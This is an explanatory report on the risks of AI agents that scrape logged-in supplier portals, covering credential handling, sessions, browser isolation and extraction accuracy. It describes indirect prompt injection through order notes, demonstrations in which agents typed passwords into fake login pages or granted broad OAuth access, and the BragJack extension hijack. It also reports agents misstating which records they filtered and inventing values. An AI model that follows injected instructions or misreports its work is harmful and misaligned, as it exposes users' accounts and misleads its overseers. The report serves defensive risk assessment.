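# Security and reliability risks of AI agents that scrape supplier portals and other logged-in business web applications

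## How an AI agent works inside a logged-in supplier portal

A supplier portal is a website with a login through which a supplier and its business customers exchange orders, prices, invoices and documents. Staff log in, look up what has changed and copy it into their company's purchasing or accounting system. Some companies now give this work to an AI agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly looks at a screen or page, chooses an action and carries it out. Copying data from web pages by program is called scraping. An agent that scrapes a portal uses the company's account, and it may also have to confirm orders or upload invoices. The risks are that it copies something wrongly, does something nobody wanted, or serves someone other than the company that runs it.

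### Who runs the portal and what it holds

Either the buyer or the seller can run a supplier portal. Manufacturers, for example, run them for their distributors. Panduit's *Distributor Portal FAQs* describes a portal where distributors of its electrical and network hardware enter a part number to see the current stock, minimum order quantity, unit of measure, net cost, published cost and total. The same login gives them access to past orders, invoices, special pricing agreements and a shopping cart for submitting orders. According to Siemens' *SiePortal User Guide* (2025), anyone can browse the company's products, but only business account holders can see individual prices, availability and order status. Siemens approves these accounts by hand, which takes one to seven business days.

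Large customers also run portals for their suppliers to log in to. *Vendor collaboration with customers* describes the portal in Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software, where a supplier can accept an order, reject it, or accept it with changes to dates, quantities or items. The supplier can also bid on requests for quotation and update some of the details the customer keeps about it, such as addresses and tax registration numbers. In Workday's portal, described in *Supplier Portal*, suppliers can also change the bank accounts the customer pays into and, if the customer is a healthcare provider, search orders by patient ID.

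Platform companies such as Coupa stand between buyers and suppliers. A supplier can use one Coupa login to serve many customers, each with its own catalog, invoices and remit-to address (where the customer sends payment). The portal operator (the company that runs the website) may therefore be the seller, the buyer or a third firm.

For an agent, the main difference between supplier-run and buyer-run portals is the harm a wrong click can do. The agent can buy goods that nobody needs in a supplier-run portal, while in a buyer-run portal it can promise a delivery, bill the wrong amount or redirect a payment.

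### Why firms scrape portals

Companies have two established ways to exchange such data without a screen. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data from another in a documented format. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is a family of standard messages that companies' systems use to send each other orders and invoices. Portals exist largely for firms that have neither. Microsoft intends its module for vendors without an EDI connection to the customer's system. On SAP Business Network, a trading platform, suppliers can open a free standard account, but it excludes EDI and similar connections, according to SAP's *Categorizing Supplier Account Types*. Suppliers that want these connections need an enterprise account, whose fees depend on the number and value of their transactions. Suppliers without them confirm order lines, announce shipments and create invoices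 on screen.

An interface may also lack the data a firm needs. The two catalog interfaces in the Siemens guide transfer product data and shopping carts to the buyer's purchasing system, but neither, as Siemens describes them, returns the status of an open order. The user finds that on the order page, where Siemens' *Overview of Your Orders* offers an export to Excel.

Few European firms use EDI. According to Cross-Border Magazine's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU*, 23.59% of EU enterprises sold electronically in 2024, but only 2.9% sold through EDI-type messages alone and 2.7% through both EDI and the web. Among enterprises that sold electronically in 2022, 19.6% of small ones and 39% of medium ones had EDI-type sales, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics*. These figures also count web shops for consumers, so they can't be used to estimate how many firms depend on supplier portals.

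Vendors sell agents to fill this gap. TinyFish's *Web Agents for Procurement* describes uses such as a daily check of open orders across 12 portals, but states that its use cases do not come from actual procurement customers. *The real risk in vendor portal automation isn't a broken bot* (Seo, 2026), written for the vendor AskUI, describes an automotive supplier that received one request for a quote as roughly forty files. The agent logs in, downloads the files and sorts them, and a person reviews the quote before it goes out. Both pages are marketing, so they show that such automation is on sale but provide little evidence of how well it works.

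### A distributor with twelve portals

Suppose a distributor of electrical parts has an agent that logs in to 12 portals each morning. Some belong to manufacturers the distributor buys from, and others to large customers it sells to. In each portal, the agent reads about 50 order lines and copies 8 fields from each: order number, line number, part number, quantity, unit of measure, net price, delivery date and status. That makes about 600 lines and 4,800 values a morning. Occasionally, the agent also confirms a customer's order or uploads an invoice.

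The counts are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, but the fields are close to what real portals display. SupplyOn, which runs a portal for manufacturers and their suppliers, shows the price per price unit, the net amount, the requested delivery date and the required quantity for each position on an order. The price unit matters because 14.75 per piece and 14.75 per hundred pieces look the same in a column of numbers.

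Five parties affect how the agent works. The agent acts on behalf of the distributor. The portal operator decides what the account may do and can redesign the pages at any time. Other firms write part of what the agent reads. For example, customers on Microsoft's portal can attach documents to an order or an order line, and in Coupa's *Purchase Order Collaboration with Buyers*, buyers and suppliers exchange messages about an order inside the portal. The agent's vendor supplies the program that drives the browser and may run it on its own servers. The model provider operates the language model, which needs the page's contents to choose the next action. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

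### One cycle of the agent

Logging in starts a session, during which the website treats every request from the agent's browser as coming from the account holder. The agent works in a loop, alternating between observing and acting. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the agent completes the task, cannot make progress, or decides to stop. To read one order in a portal like Panduit's, the agent would click "Orders", type a date range, click "Search", open an order from the results and read its lines. Each step takes at least one pass through the loop.

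A pass begins with the model receiving the page, which can come in several forms. A screenshot is a picture of the displayed page. The page structure, or DOM, is the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. *OS-Omni* (2026) defines the accessibility tree as a model of the on-screen content that the operating system or browser generates for assistive technologies such as screen readers. It is usually much more compact than the full DOM. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common way to write the accessibility tree as text, with one line per element giving an identifier, a role, a name and a value. A submit button might appear as `[412] button "Submit Order"`, and the model can then reply with an instruction to click element 412.

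Each way of representing a page to the agent leaves something out. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can select a button further down, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out, whereas the page structure or the accessibility tree may already include elements outside the visible area. A table of 50 order lines will often need several screenshots, and the agent has to keep track of where the last one ended. Some text appears only when the agent interacts with the page. Panduit, for example, tells its users to always hover over the information icon on the price page, and an agent that doesn't will miss whatever the icon reveals.

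The accessibility tree loses information less obviously. BrowserGym, a research toolkit for web agents, removes containers that have no properties of their own. *Region4Web* notes that this turns items the page had grouped together into a flat list, so its method keeps some of these containers. If a portal builds its order lines from such containers, the model would have only the sequence of the list to match prices to parts. Images and links without a text label are also a problem, since a red symbol for a late delivery could reach the model as an element with no name. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience with an agent in production, recommends using the accessibility tree as the main input and adding screenshots for highly visual content or elements that the tree does not capture.

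The model next chooses an action, a step that the survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) formalizes. At step *t*, the agent has an observation *o*ₜ of the page and retrieves relevant memory *m*ₜ, such as a record of earlier steps. The model then draws a proposed action from a probability distribution π(· | *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ), so two runs over an identical page can differ. In Xu's version, a separate check then tests whether the proposal has a valid form and complies with policy, and the program executes it only if it passes. An agent without that check sends whatever the model proposed straight to the browser.

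The action is a click, typed text, a move to another address or occasionally a short script. The browser applies it to the live page, which may have changed since the model last saw it. *Atomicity for Agents* treats this gap between looking and acting as a security weakness in its own right. The click may open a dialog, load new content or submit data. The agent then reads the resulting page, which is often its only evidence that the action worked, and the cycle starts over.

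This cycle does not distinguish read actions, which only retrieve information, from write actions, which change something in the portal, such as an order or a bank detail. The browser handles "next page" and "Submit Order" alike as clicks on an element, so whoever builds the agent has to add the distinction. Xu proposes that agents deliberate little over read-only queries but require extra verification or a person's approval for irreversible operations such as payments.

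### The older method: scripted robots

Firms automated portals long before language models, mostly with robotic process automation. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes how a software robot records a user's sequence of actions, such as filling in a form, and replays it exactly. The robot finds elements on a page using selectors, which are rules that specify an element's location, such as the third column of a given table. No model interprets the page, so the same page gives the same result every time.

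A robot that reads the price from the third column will copy the wrong thing or stop if somebody moves the price to the fourth. This can happen even when the operator hasn't redesigned the portal. The Bank of England's *Reviewing PO Status*, a guide for suppliers to its Oracle portal, warns that screens may not match the pictures because columns can be added, removed and reordered. An agent can look for the "net price" heading wherever it is, which is the main argument for using one.

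On a page that doesn't change, the robot has the advantage. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the robot and the agent on a real portal with a login, though one that belonged to a medical laboratory. Both programs used a physician's own credentials to find patients by name, download their mammography and breast ultrasound reports, and skip letters with confusingly similar titles. They processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The agent combined the open-source tool browser-use with Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap Google model.

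| | Scripted robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to collect or leave a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent's results also varied more between the two weeks. Both programs reached 100% on every step that Schulz and colleagues tracked (login, patient search and complete download), so a log of completed steps would not have revealed the errors. A patient counted as complete once the program had collected all the expected reports, which suggests that the errors were mostly surplus documents.

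These results are at best a rough guide for the distributor. The task was to pick documents from a list, and it did not involve transcribing prices or submitting anything. A stronger model might also close the gap in accuracy. The laboratory's pages stayed stable, so the experiment did not test the agent's supposed ability to handle page changes.

*Get Experience from Practice* mentions Workflow Use, an extension of browser-use that generates a script for replaying an identical workflow. A distributor could run such a script each morning and use the model only when the script fails.

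### Failures with and without an attacker

Most failures happen without an attacker. An agent may read a table before it has finished loading, or read 03/04 as 3 April on a portal that writes the month first. The troublesome cases are silent failures, in which a run ends with a success status although the data are wrong or the action did not have the intended effect. TinyFish, for example, warns its customers that the "complete" signal from its service means only that the session has finished, and that the price may still be missing.

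Other failures are deliberate. An attacker may steal the login, or may place instructions in content the agent will read so that it follows them instead of its user's. This second attack is known as indirect prompt injection. The instructions could be in a note on an order line or in an attached PDF.

The distributor can estimate the rate of accidental errors by checking a sample of its 4,800 values against the portal. But a high average accuracy is weak evidence of how the agent will fare against attackers, because they target the one value or action that benefits them and repeat whatever worked.

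Both misreading and hijacking can do more harm when the agent is logged in. On a public web page, an agent that misreads the content spoils its owner's data, and a hijacked agent has little to give away because no account is open. In a logged-in session, the agent can see negotiated prices and sometimes far more sensitive records, and its actions count as the distributor's own. Microsoft's *Configure vendor collaboration* describes a setting that changes an order to "Confirmed" as soon as the supplier accepts it, and the same portal lets suppliers set up their own bank information. For a distributor selling through this portal, a mistaken click by the agent could commit it to a delivery, and a hijacked agent with sufficient rights could change where the distributor's customers send their money.

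The login largely limits who can put text in front of the agent to the operator and the distributor's trading partners. But a criminal who takes over a partner's account can write to the agent under the name of a customer the distributor has dealt with for years.

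## Passwords, sessions and whose authority the agent uses

The distributor's agent has to log in to a portal before it can read order lines, so someone has to store 12 sets of credentials (passwords, codes and other proofs of identity) where the agent can use them every morning. Vendors now sell reasonable ways to keep those credentials secret. But secrecy doesn't limit what the agent can do in the session after login, which is when it does its work.

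### How the password gets into the login form

The simplest way to give an agent a password is to write it into the agent's instructions. The model then replies with an action that types the password into the login form. This sends the password to the model provider's servers and may leave copies in the agent's logs. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025), a post for the password manager company 1Password, explains that users do this because agents otherwise stop at login pages and wait for a human.

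A safer design keeps the password in a separate program and gives the model only a name for it. An earlier version of Browser Use, the open-source tool that Schulz and colleagues ran on the laboratory portal, showed the model placeholders such as `x_pass` and filled in the real values after the model replied. A later screenshot could still expose a value, so the documentation advised turning screenshots off. In a newer version, the model calls `type_secret('password')` to enter the password. Before typing it, Browser Use checks the address of the frame (the page itself or a page embedded in it) that will receive the keystrokes. If it can't determine the address, it won't type a secret that the user has tied to a domain.

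Many portals send users to a separate domain to sign in, so for this check the distributor has to list the domain that hosts the login form. Browser Use warns against allowing every frame or a provider's whole parent domain instead, because the secret could then go to pages that should not receive it.

Password managers can let a person approve an agent's logins. When Anthropic's agent Claude reaches a login page, it sends a request to 1Password, which shows the user the login. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse. If the user approves, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, 1Password then checks that the page does not expose the credentials, and clears the fields if the login fails. Claude learns which login it used but does not receive the password or one-time code.

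The approval step is also the main drawback for the distributor. 1Password allows no standing approvals, so each new agent session needs a new approval prompt. Twelve logins a morning over an assumed 250 working days makes 3,000 prompts a year, almost all routine. An employee who has already approved a thousand prompts probably won't read the next one closely, and the agent can't start until that employee is at a computer.

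### The second factor

Many websites also ask for a second factor, often a six-digit code from an authenticator app. The app and the website share a secret called the seed, and both use it with the current time to calculate the same code, which usually changes every 30 seconds. Anyone who has the seed can produce valid codes for as long as the website accepts that seed. Browser Use can store the seed and enter the current code itself.

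Storing the password with the seed that generates the login codes lets the agent log in unattended, but it weakens the second factor. The code is meant to stop a thief who has only the password, and a thief who copies both the password and the seed can log in at will. The code still helps if the password leaks somewhere else, for example because an employee reused it on another site.

Codes sent by text message or email are more awkward, because either an employee has to pass them on or the agent needs access to a mailbox. The mailbox is one more session to protect, and an attacker who controls it may be able to reset the portal passwords.

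A passkey, a cryptographic key that signs login requests, would protect better against fake login pages. It works only for the website that registered it, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. However, 1Password does not yet support passkeys in its Claude integration, and it warns that "sign in with Google" buttons may not work either.

### What the session cookie permits

After a successful login, the portal sends the browser a session cookie, typically a long random string. The browser attaches it to every later request, and the portal checks the string instead of asking for the password again. In most systems, anyone who copies the cookie can continue the session from another computer.

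Criminals already steal session tokens. CyberHoot's *Sneaky Browser Extensions Are Hijacking ChatGPT Sessions* (2026) describes malicious browser extensions that captured the tokens of logged-in ChatGPT users and sent them to attackers, who needed no password and triggered no second-factor prompt. Some of the extensions came from official stores.

Browser Use recommends loading saved login cookies instead of passwords where possible, which keeps the password away from the agent altogether. A stolen cookie eventually expires, but until then, anyone who has the cookie file can open the account without a second factor, so the file needs as much protection as the password.

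A portal may end a session after a period without requests (an idle limit) or after a fixed total time, however busy the user is (an absolute limit). The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend at most one hour of inactivity and 24 hours in total for sessions that require two-factor authentication. NIST wrote them for government services, and supplier portals may set longer limits. If a session expires mid-run, the agent's next click may return a login page instead of an order table, and the agent must not record this as a day without orders.

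*Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* (travis.media) points out that 1Password's nine-hour cap applies to the stored copy of the credential and does not sign the agent out of the website. The agent should therefore log out when it finishes. Logging out normally tells the portal to cancel the session, whereas closing the window may leave a copied cookie valid for hours.

Credential filling does not restrict what the agent can do between login and logout. During that time, according to the software review site Toolradar, the agent has "whatever that account can do". In some portals that includes changing bank details, even if the model never received the password.

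### Fake login pages and access grants

Security Boulevard's *Browser AI Agents* (2025) reproduces a post by SquareX, which sells browser security software. The post includes two demonstrations, both using the Browser Use framework, of how an agent can give someone else access to an account.

In one attack, the user asked the agent to log in to Salesforce, a service for managing sales, and write a sales pitch. The agent searched for Salesforce on Google and clicked the first result, which was the attacker's advertisement. This led to a fake login page with a suspicious address, where the agent typed in the user's credentials. The fake site then forwarded the agent to the real one, where it logged in again and finished the job. The user received the expected result and had no reason to suspect a theft.

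In the other, the agent had to research start-ups and send a summary through a file-sharing website. It again picked the first search result, a malicious app, and clicked to sign up with Google. This opened Google's genuine page for OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder give an app access without handing over the password. The app requested permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Google Drive files. The agent granted it, uploaded the summary and completed the task.

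These demonstrations come from SquareX, a vendor with a product to sell. They show that the attacks can work, but SquareX gave no success rate, so they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a current agent. Security Boulevard (2025) later carried a SquareX press release about a similar case, in which Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, granted access to the victim's email and Google Drive.

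The distributor could largely avoid the fake login page, since it knows the addresses of its 12 portals and never needs to search for them. A domain check like the one in Browser Use would also have blocked the agent from entering the password on the impostor's site. Neither the check nor a hidden password would have stopped the Google Drive grant, because the agent was on a genuine Google page, where it selected a profile and clicked "allow". An agent could give away access in the same way on a portal that has a page for inviting another user or connecting outside software.

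### The confused deputy

In computer science, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

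The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer could not have written to that file directly, but the compiler had permission, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources. It was supposed to use Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Extra checks did not help much. For example, a ban on writing debugging output to SYSX would also have blocked users with a legitimate reason to put it there.

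His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file the customer was allowed to write to. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. The distributor's agent is in much the same position as the compiler because it holds the distributor's authority in the portals while reading text that customers and manufacturers wrote. If an instruction hidden in an order note leads it to cancel another order, the portal receives a valid request from the distributor's account. The agent is arguably easier to confuse than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer had one field for a file name, whereas any text on a portal page becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its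 next action.

A capability for this agent might be a reference that lets it confirm one particular order and do nothing else. Portals generally issue accounts instead, and each account carries all of its holder's permissions. The distributor can still limit how many accounts the agent can use at once.

### One shared browser or 12 isolated ones

Browsers use the same-origin policy to help stop websites from using each other's sessions. A script from one origin (a web address's combination of protocol, domain and port) generally cannot read pages from another, so a malicious site in one tab can't read the orders in the next. An agent that can switch tabs isn't subject to this rule, because it acts as the user, who is allowed to see every tab. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted by Forkast, says browsers with such agents "dismantle that security boundary".

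Suppose the distributor's agent uses one browser that is signed in to all 12 portals, and something in one portal takes control of it. The attacker can then reach all 12 sessions, including the 600 order lines and 4,800 values that the agent reads each morning. If each portal has a separate browser, with its own cookies and no access to the others, the same attack reaches one session, with 50 lines and 400 values. In both cases the attacker can usually reach more than these counts show, because an account usually also gives access to past orders and, in some portals, bank details.

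Isolation matters just as much for the average number of portals exposed each morning. Let *p* be the chance that a given portal contains something that takes over the agent, and assume the portals are independent. With isolated browsers, the expected number of exposed portals is 12*p*. With a shared browser, a single hostile portal exposes all 12, so the expected number is 12 × (1 − (1 − *p*)¹²). If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that gives 0.12 portals a morning with isolation and 1.36 without. Isolation keeps a takeover at one portal from spreading to the other 11, but it doesn't make the initial takeover less likely.

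The distributor gets this benefit only if the portals are actually isolated from one another. A shared mailbox for login codes gives each of the 12 browsers a way into the others' accounts, and so does a password store that lets any agent request any password. A shared memory of earlier runs could carry an instruction from one portal to the next. Running the portals one after another in the same browser doesn't isolate them if the earlier sessions stay signed in.

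### When another extension takes control

An attacker with a malicious extension already installed in the agent's browser can attack the agent without putting anything in a portal. In September 2026 the firm Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains how the attacks worked.

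In each product, a privileged component inside the browser carries out actions such as clicking or taking screenshots, while the model runs on the company's servers. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions can't command the component directly, but they can have permission to alter web pages. The researchers' extension used that permission and another for changing network traffic to insert its own code into the trusted page and issue commands from there. Unlike the hidden order note, this attack did not depend on misleading the model.

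The extension gained control of the agent in four of the products. In Chrome, it could not control the agent but could read local files, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in version 143.0.7499.192 in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in version 150.0.4078.48 on 2 July. The evidence for the other three products comes from Forever Security's own account. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the makers of those three products paid bounties, but a bounty means only that a company accepted the report, not that it fixed the flaw.

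BragJack was a demonstration, and The Hacker News reports no real attacks of this kind. The attack requires the attacker's extension to be on the user's computer, which is realistic because the ChatGPT session thieves also got their extensions onto users' computers. The distributor can remove most of this risk by giving the agent a browser with only the extensions it needs.

### Where the agent runs and whose account it uses

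The quickest way to start is to run the agent in an employee's own browser, where the employee is already signed in to the portals. That browser is probably also signed in to email and the company's accounting system, and has the employee's extensions installed. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, a developer's blog post, advises giving the agent its own browser profile with only the accounts it needs. If a portal allows more than one user per company, the distributor can go further and ask the portal's operator for a separate account for the agent.

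A cloud browser runs on a vendor's servers. 1Password describes an integration with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. The user approves a login on a desktop computer, and 1Password sends it encrypted to an extension in the remote browser, which fills in the form. Browserbase can't list the user's stored logins or retrieve one without approval, but it may be able to tell that a matching login exists even when the user refuses.

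However, the session cookie and the pages the agent opens are still in the remote browser. A break-in at the vendor could therefore expose live sessions even if no password leaked. Assuming the vendor has 200 customers like the distributor, it would handle 2,400 portal sessions each morning, which would make it a far more attractive target than any one customer.

| | Employee's own browser | Dedicated account, separate browser | Vendor's cloud browser |
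|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the session cookie | Employee's computer | A computer the distributor controls | Vendor's servers |
| Reach of a hijacked agent | Every site where the employee is signed in | One portal, within the account's rights | One portal, if the vendor isolates each run |
| Others who might misuse the session | Malicious extensions, malware on the computer | Malware on the computer | Vendor's staff, anyone who breaks in there |
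| Name in the portal's log | The employee | The agent's account | Whichever account the distributor supplied |

The distributor can combine a dedicated account with a cloud browser. This may be the best choice for a small firm, because a specialist vendor might look after its servers better than the firm looks after an office computer. The firm then has to ask how the vendor separates customers and how soon it deletes their sessions.

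### Telling the agent from the employee

If an agent uses a purchasing clerk's account, the portal's ordinary log is unlikely to settle a dispute over who confirmed an order. An entry showing that the clerk confirmed an order at 06:12 could mean that the clerk did it, or that the agent did it correctly, by mistake or under an attacker's control. A thief with a copied cookie would leave the same entry. SquareX's post in Security Boulevard goes too far in saying that neither the browser nor the service provider can tell a user's actions from those of an agent working on the user's behalf, since an unusual network address or typing speed may reveal the agent.

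Shared accounts cause problems even when there is no dispute. If three employees and an agent use one login, the distributor can't shut out the agent without changing the password for everyone. Schulz and colleagues ran their programs under a physician's login, so an ordinary access log would record the downloads as the physician's.

A dedicated account separates the agent's activity from the staff's, but it does not show which employee assigned the task, or whether the agent followed that employee or a hidden instruction. The distributor needs its own log for that, with the task, the person who requested it, and each page and action in order. The password manager's records can only supplement this log, because they cover logins and not what happens afterwards. 1Password's description of its Browserbase integration still lists detailed audit logs as a future feature.

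The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a standard for exchanging access tokens, RFC 8693, in 2020. It already makes the necessary distinction between impersonation, in which a service can't tell a program from the person it acts for, and delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity. A delegated token can name both the person and the program.

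In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, argues that agents should work under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. A draft submitted to the IETF the same year, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, proposes a consent page that names the agent and a token that identifies both the agent and the user. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software agents. Among other things, NIST asked how to trace an agent's actions back to the person who authorized them.

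Most of this work concerns tokens that programs present to APIs. An agent that logs in through a web form receives an ordinary session cookie, which normally does not identify the agent separately from the account holder. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing something closer to what the distributor needs, a way for automated programs to sign their web requests with a cryptographic key so that a website can verify who operates them. A portal could record that signature beside the account name and distinguish the agent from the clerk even when they share a login. The signature would not prove that the distributor wanted the order confirmed, and it would help only on portals that check it.

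## Wrong and missing values in scraped data

After logging in, the agent has to turn what a portal displays into rows of a table. It finds the order lines, reads the fields in each one, interprets the values and records them. Page redesigns cause errors, but each of these steps can also fail on an unchanged page, usually without an error message.

### Finding every row

Many portals split long lists into pages of, say, 50 orders. An agent that reads only the first page returns a table of real orders, with nothing to show that others are missing. Other portals load more rows only when the user scrolls. Some of these also remove rows from the page structure once they leave the screen, so an agent that scrolls to the bottom before reading gets only the end of the list.

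The list can also shift while the agent is reading it. Suppose an order on the first page closes just before the agent clicks "next", and the portal removes it from the list of open orders. The first order on the second page then moves up to the first page, which the agent has already read, so the agent misses it.

A saved filter can hide many records from the agent. If a clerk limited the list to overdue orders yesterday and the portal stored that setting with the account, the agent sees only overdue orders today. A page from the wrong customer account also looks normal. On a platform like Coupa, where one login serves many customers, the agent may copy every line correctly but file them all under the wrong customer.

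Agents sometimes fail to apply a filter they need. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent reports that it excluded certain records although its database query included them. A scraping agent could make the same error and include cancelled orders in the distributor's list of open orders.

Very long lists can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. *InfoSeeker* (2026) documents a failure in which an agent had to list every AMD Zen processor from 2017 to 2023 without omitting any cells. Its input came to 299,751 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model accepted only 272,000. The agent returned about 18 "representative" rows instead of hundreds, with a disclaimer and advice on exporting the full list. A program that imports only the table would discard the disclaimer that a person would notice.

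### Reading and interpreting a field

Good models rarely misread text that an app displays clearly. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) includes a manual audit of three agents' failed numerical tasks in JD, a shopping app full of prices, discounts and quantities. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed the most tasks, misread almost nothing. It mostly made mistakes when counting, calculating or comparing what it had read. Weaker agents may misread more, and *OS-Omni* lists misread text among the common errors of agents that use only screenshots.

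Scanned documents are much harder to read accurately. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications. Each question had one exact figure as its answer. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly in 64.8% of its attempts. Misread digits caused 36% of all failures, most often because an agent confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. These misreadings affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on the blurriest. Faint figures were overrepresented in the questions, so agents should misread ordinary invoices less often. Still, the distributor should trust a price from an on-screen table more than one from a scanned PDF that a customer attached.

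An agent can copy every character correctly and still get the meaning wrong. A dollar sign may stand for US, Canadian or Australian dollars. "1.250" is one and a quarter on an English-language portal but 1,250 on a German one. Swapping day and month gives a wrong but valid date on the 132 days of the year when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month.

Misreading the price unit is probably the most expensive mistake for the distributor. An order for 200 cable clips at 14.75 per hundred costs 29.50, but an agent that takes 14.75 as the price of one clip would value the order at 2,950. The distributor's eight fields make the mistake more likely because they include the unit of measure but not the price unit, so even an agent that notices "per 100" has nowhere to record it.

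### Writing out the table

Some errors appear only when the agent assembles its results. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that agents sometimes find the right information but then repeat one value across several rows. In the distributor's table, this might put the same delivery date on all 50 lines. The program that saves the table can also corrupt values, for example by storing part number 004512 as a number, which drops the leading zeros.

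Empty fields are a particular problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) calls it a hallucination when a model supplies a value for a field that is empty in the source, and an omission when it leaves out a value that is there. If a delivery date is blank because the manufacturer has not yet confirmed it, an agent might fill in the date the distributor requested. That date looks plausible and hides the fact that nobody has promised the delivery. An output format that requires a date in every row encourages this, so the table needs separate entries for "blank on the portal" and "not read".

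Agents may also invent values after a technical failure. In the Treasury test, Grok 4.7 gave a number (in one case 1234.56) before reading any page in 36 of its 210 attempts, often right after a failed upload.

### Field accuracy and completeness

Field accuracy is the share of values in the agent's table that match the portal. If it is 99.5%, about 24 of the distributor's 4,800 values are wrong each morning. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 400 values from one portal are right is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. On a typical morning, only one or two of the 12 portals would produce an error-free table.

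Completeness is the share of the portal's rows that made it into the table. If a portal has 137 open orders and the agent reads only the first 50, completeness is 50/137, or 36%, even if every field it read is correct and field accuracy is 100%. Checking those 50 rows will not reveal the 87 missing orders.

An employee can measure field accuracy by picking random values from the table and checking them against the portal. If 200 values contain no error, the distributor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, which still allows 72 wrong values a day. To measure completeness, the employee has to sample orders from the portal instead and look for them in the table.

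### Benchmarks of structured extraction

Researchers usually call completeness "recall" and the share of returned rows that belong in the table "precision". In *WebLists*, Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks on the public websites of 50 cloud companies, such as listing all job postings or customer testimonials. The best existing agent they tested in full, Wilbur, had 82.0% precision but only 30.5% recall, because it tended to stop too early. OpenAI's Operator, which they tested only on job postings, had 41% precision and 8% recall, and returned nothing for 20 of the 50 companies.

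Most of the team worked for Bardeen, an automation vendor whose own agent did better, with a recall of 66.2%. It works out how to extract the first item in a list, then runs a program over the rest. Its precision was 72.5%, and it sometimes picked up unwanted rows, such as jobs from every department when the task named one. The scoring required only one column to match, so the results are weak evidence of field accuracy.

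*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well models write reusable extraction rules, using 342 queries on 15 live websites. The best system, which used GPT-4o, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 48.6, compared with 86.6 for six human experts. Lists were especially hard for the models. One method running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37.3 when the answer was a single value and 10.2 when it was a list, whereas the experts scored 87.1 and 89.0.

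Newer models find rows much more reliably than older ones. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) asked 20 agents to build 228 tables from the Korean web, such as one listing every provincial governor elected in two elections, with their party, age and vote share. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for finding the right rows. When every field in a row also had to be right, its score fell to 53.7, and it got only 19.3% of the tables entirely right. More searching did not help, since the two agents that made the most tool calls were among the lowest scorers.

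*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* shows why the number of finished runs is a poor measure of quality. After training, a small model completed 96.0% of 150 test questions, up from 50.7%. But its share of fully correct answers rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%, so most of the additional answers were at least partly wrong.

A portal should be easier to scrape than Jeong's tables, most of which required values from several websites. GPT-5.5 scored 75.1 for fully correct rows on the 27 tables whose values were all on one page, but these were also among the simplest tables. Page design also matters. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) found fewer incomplete answers when a test shop had explicit labels and structured data. None of these tests used order lists behind a login, so the distributor can't judge from them whether 99.5% is realistic for its own portals.

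### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The distributor's agent has to do a simple job correctly every morning, rather than a hard one once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of reliability. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

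The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and all four versions, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

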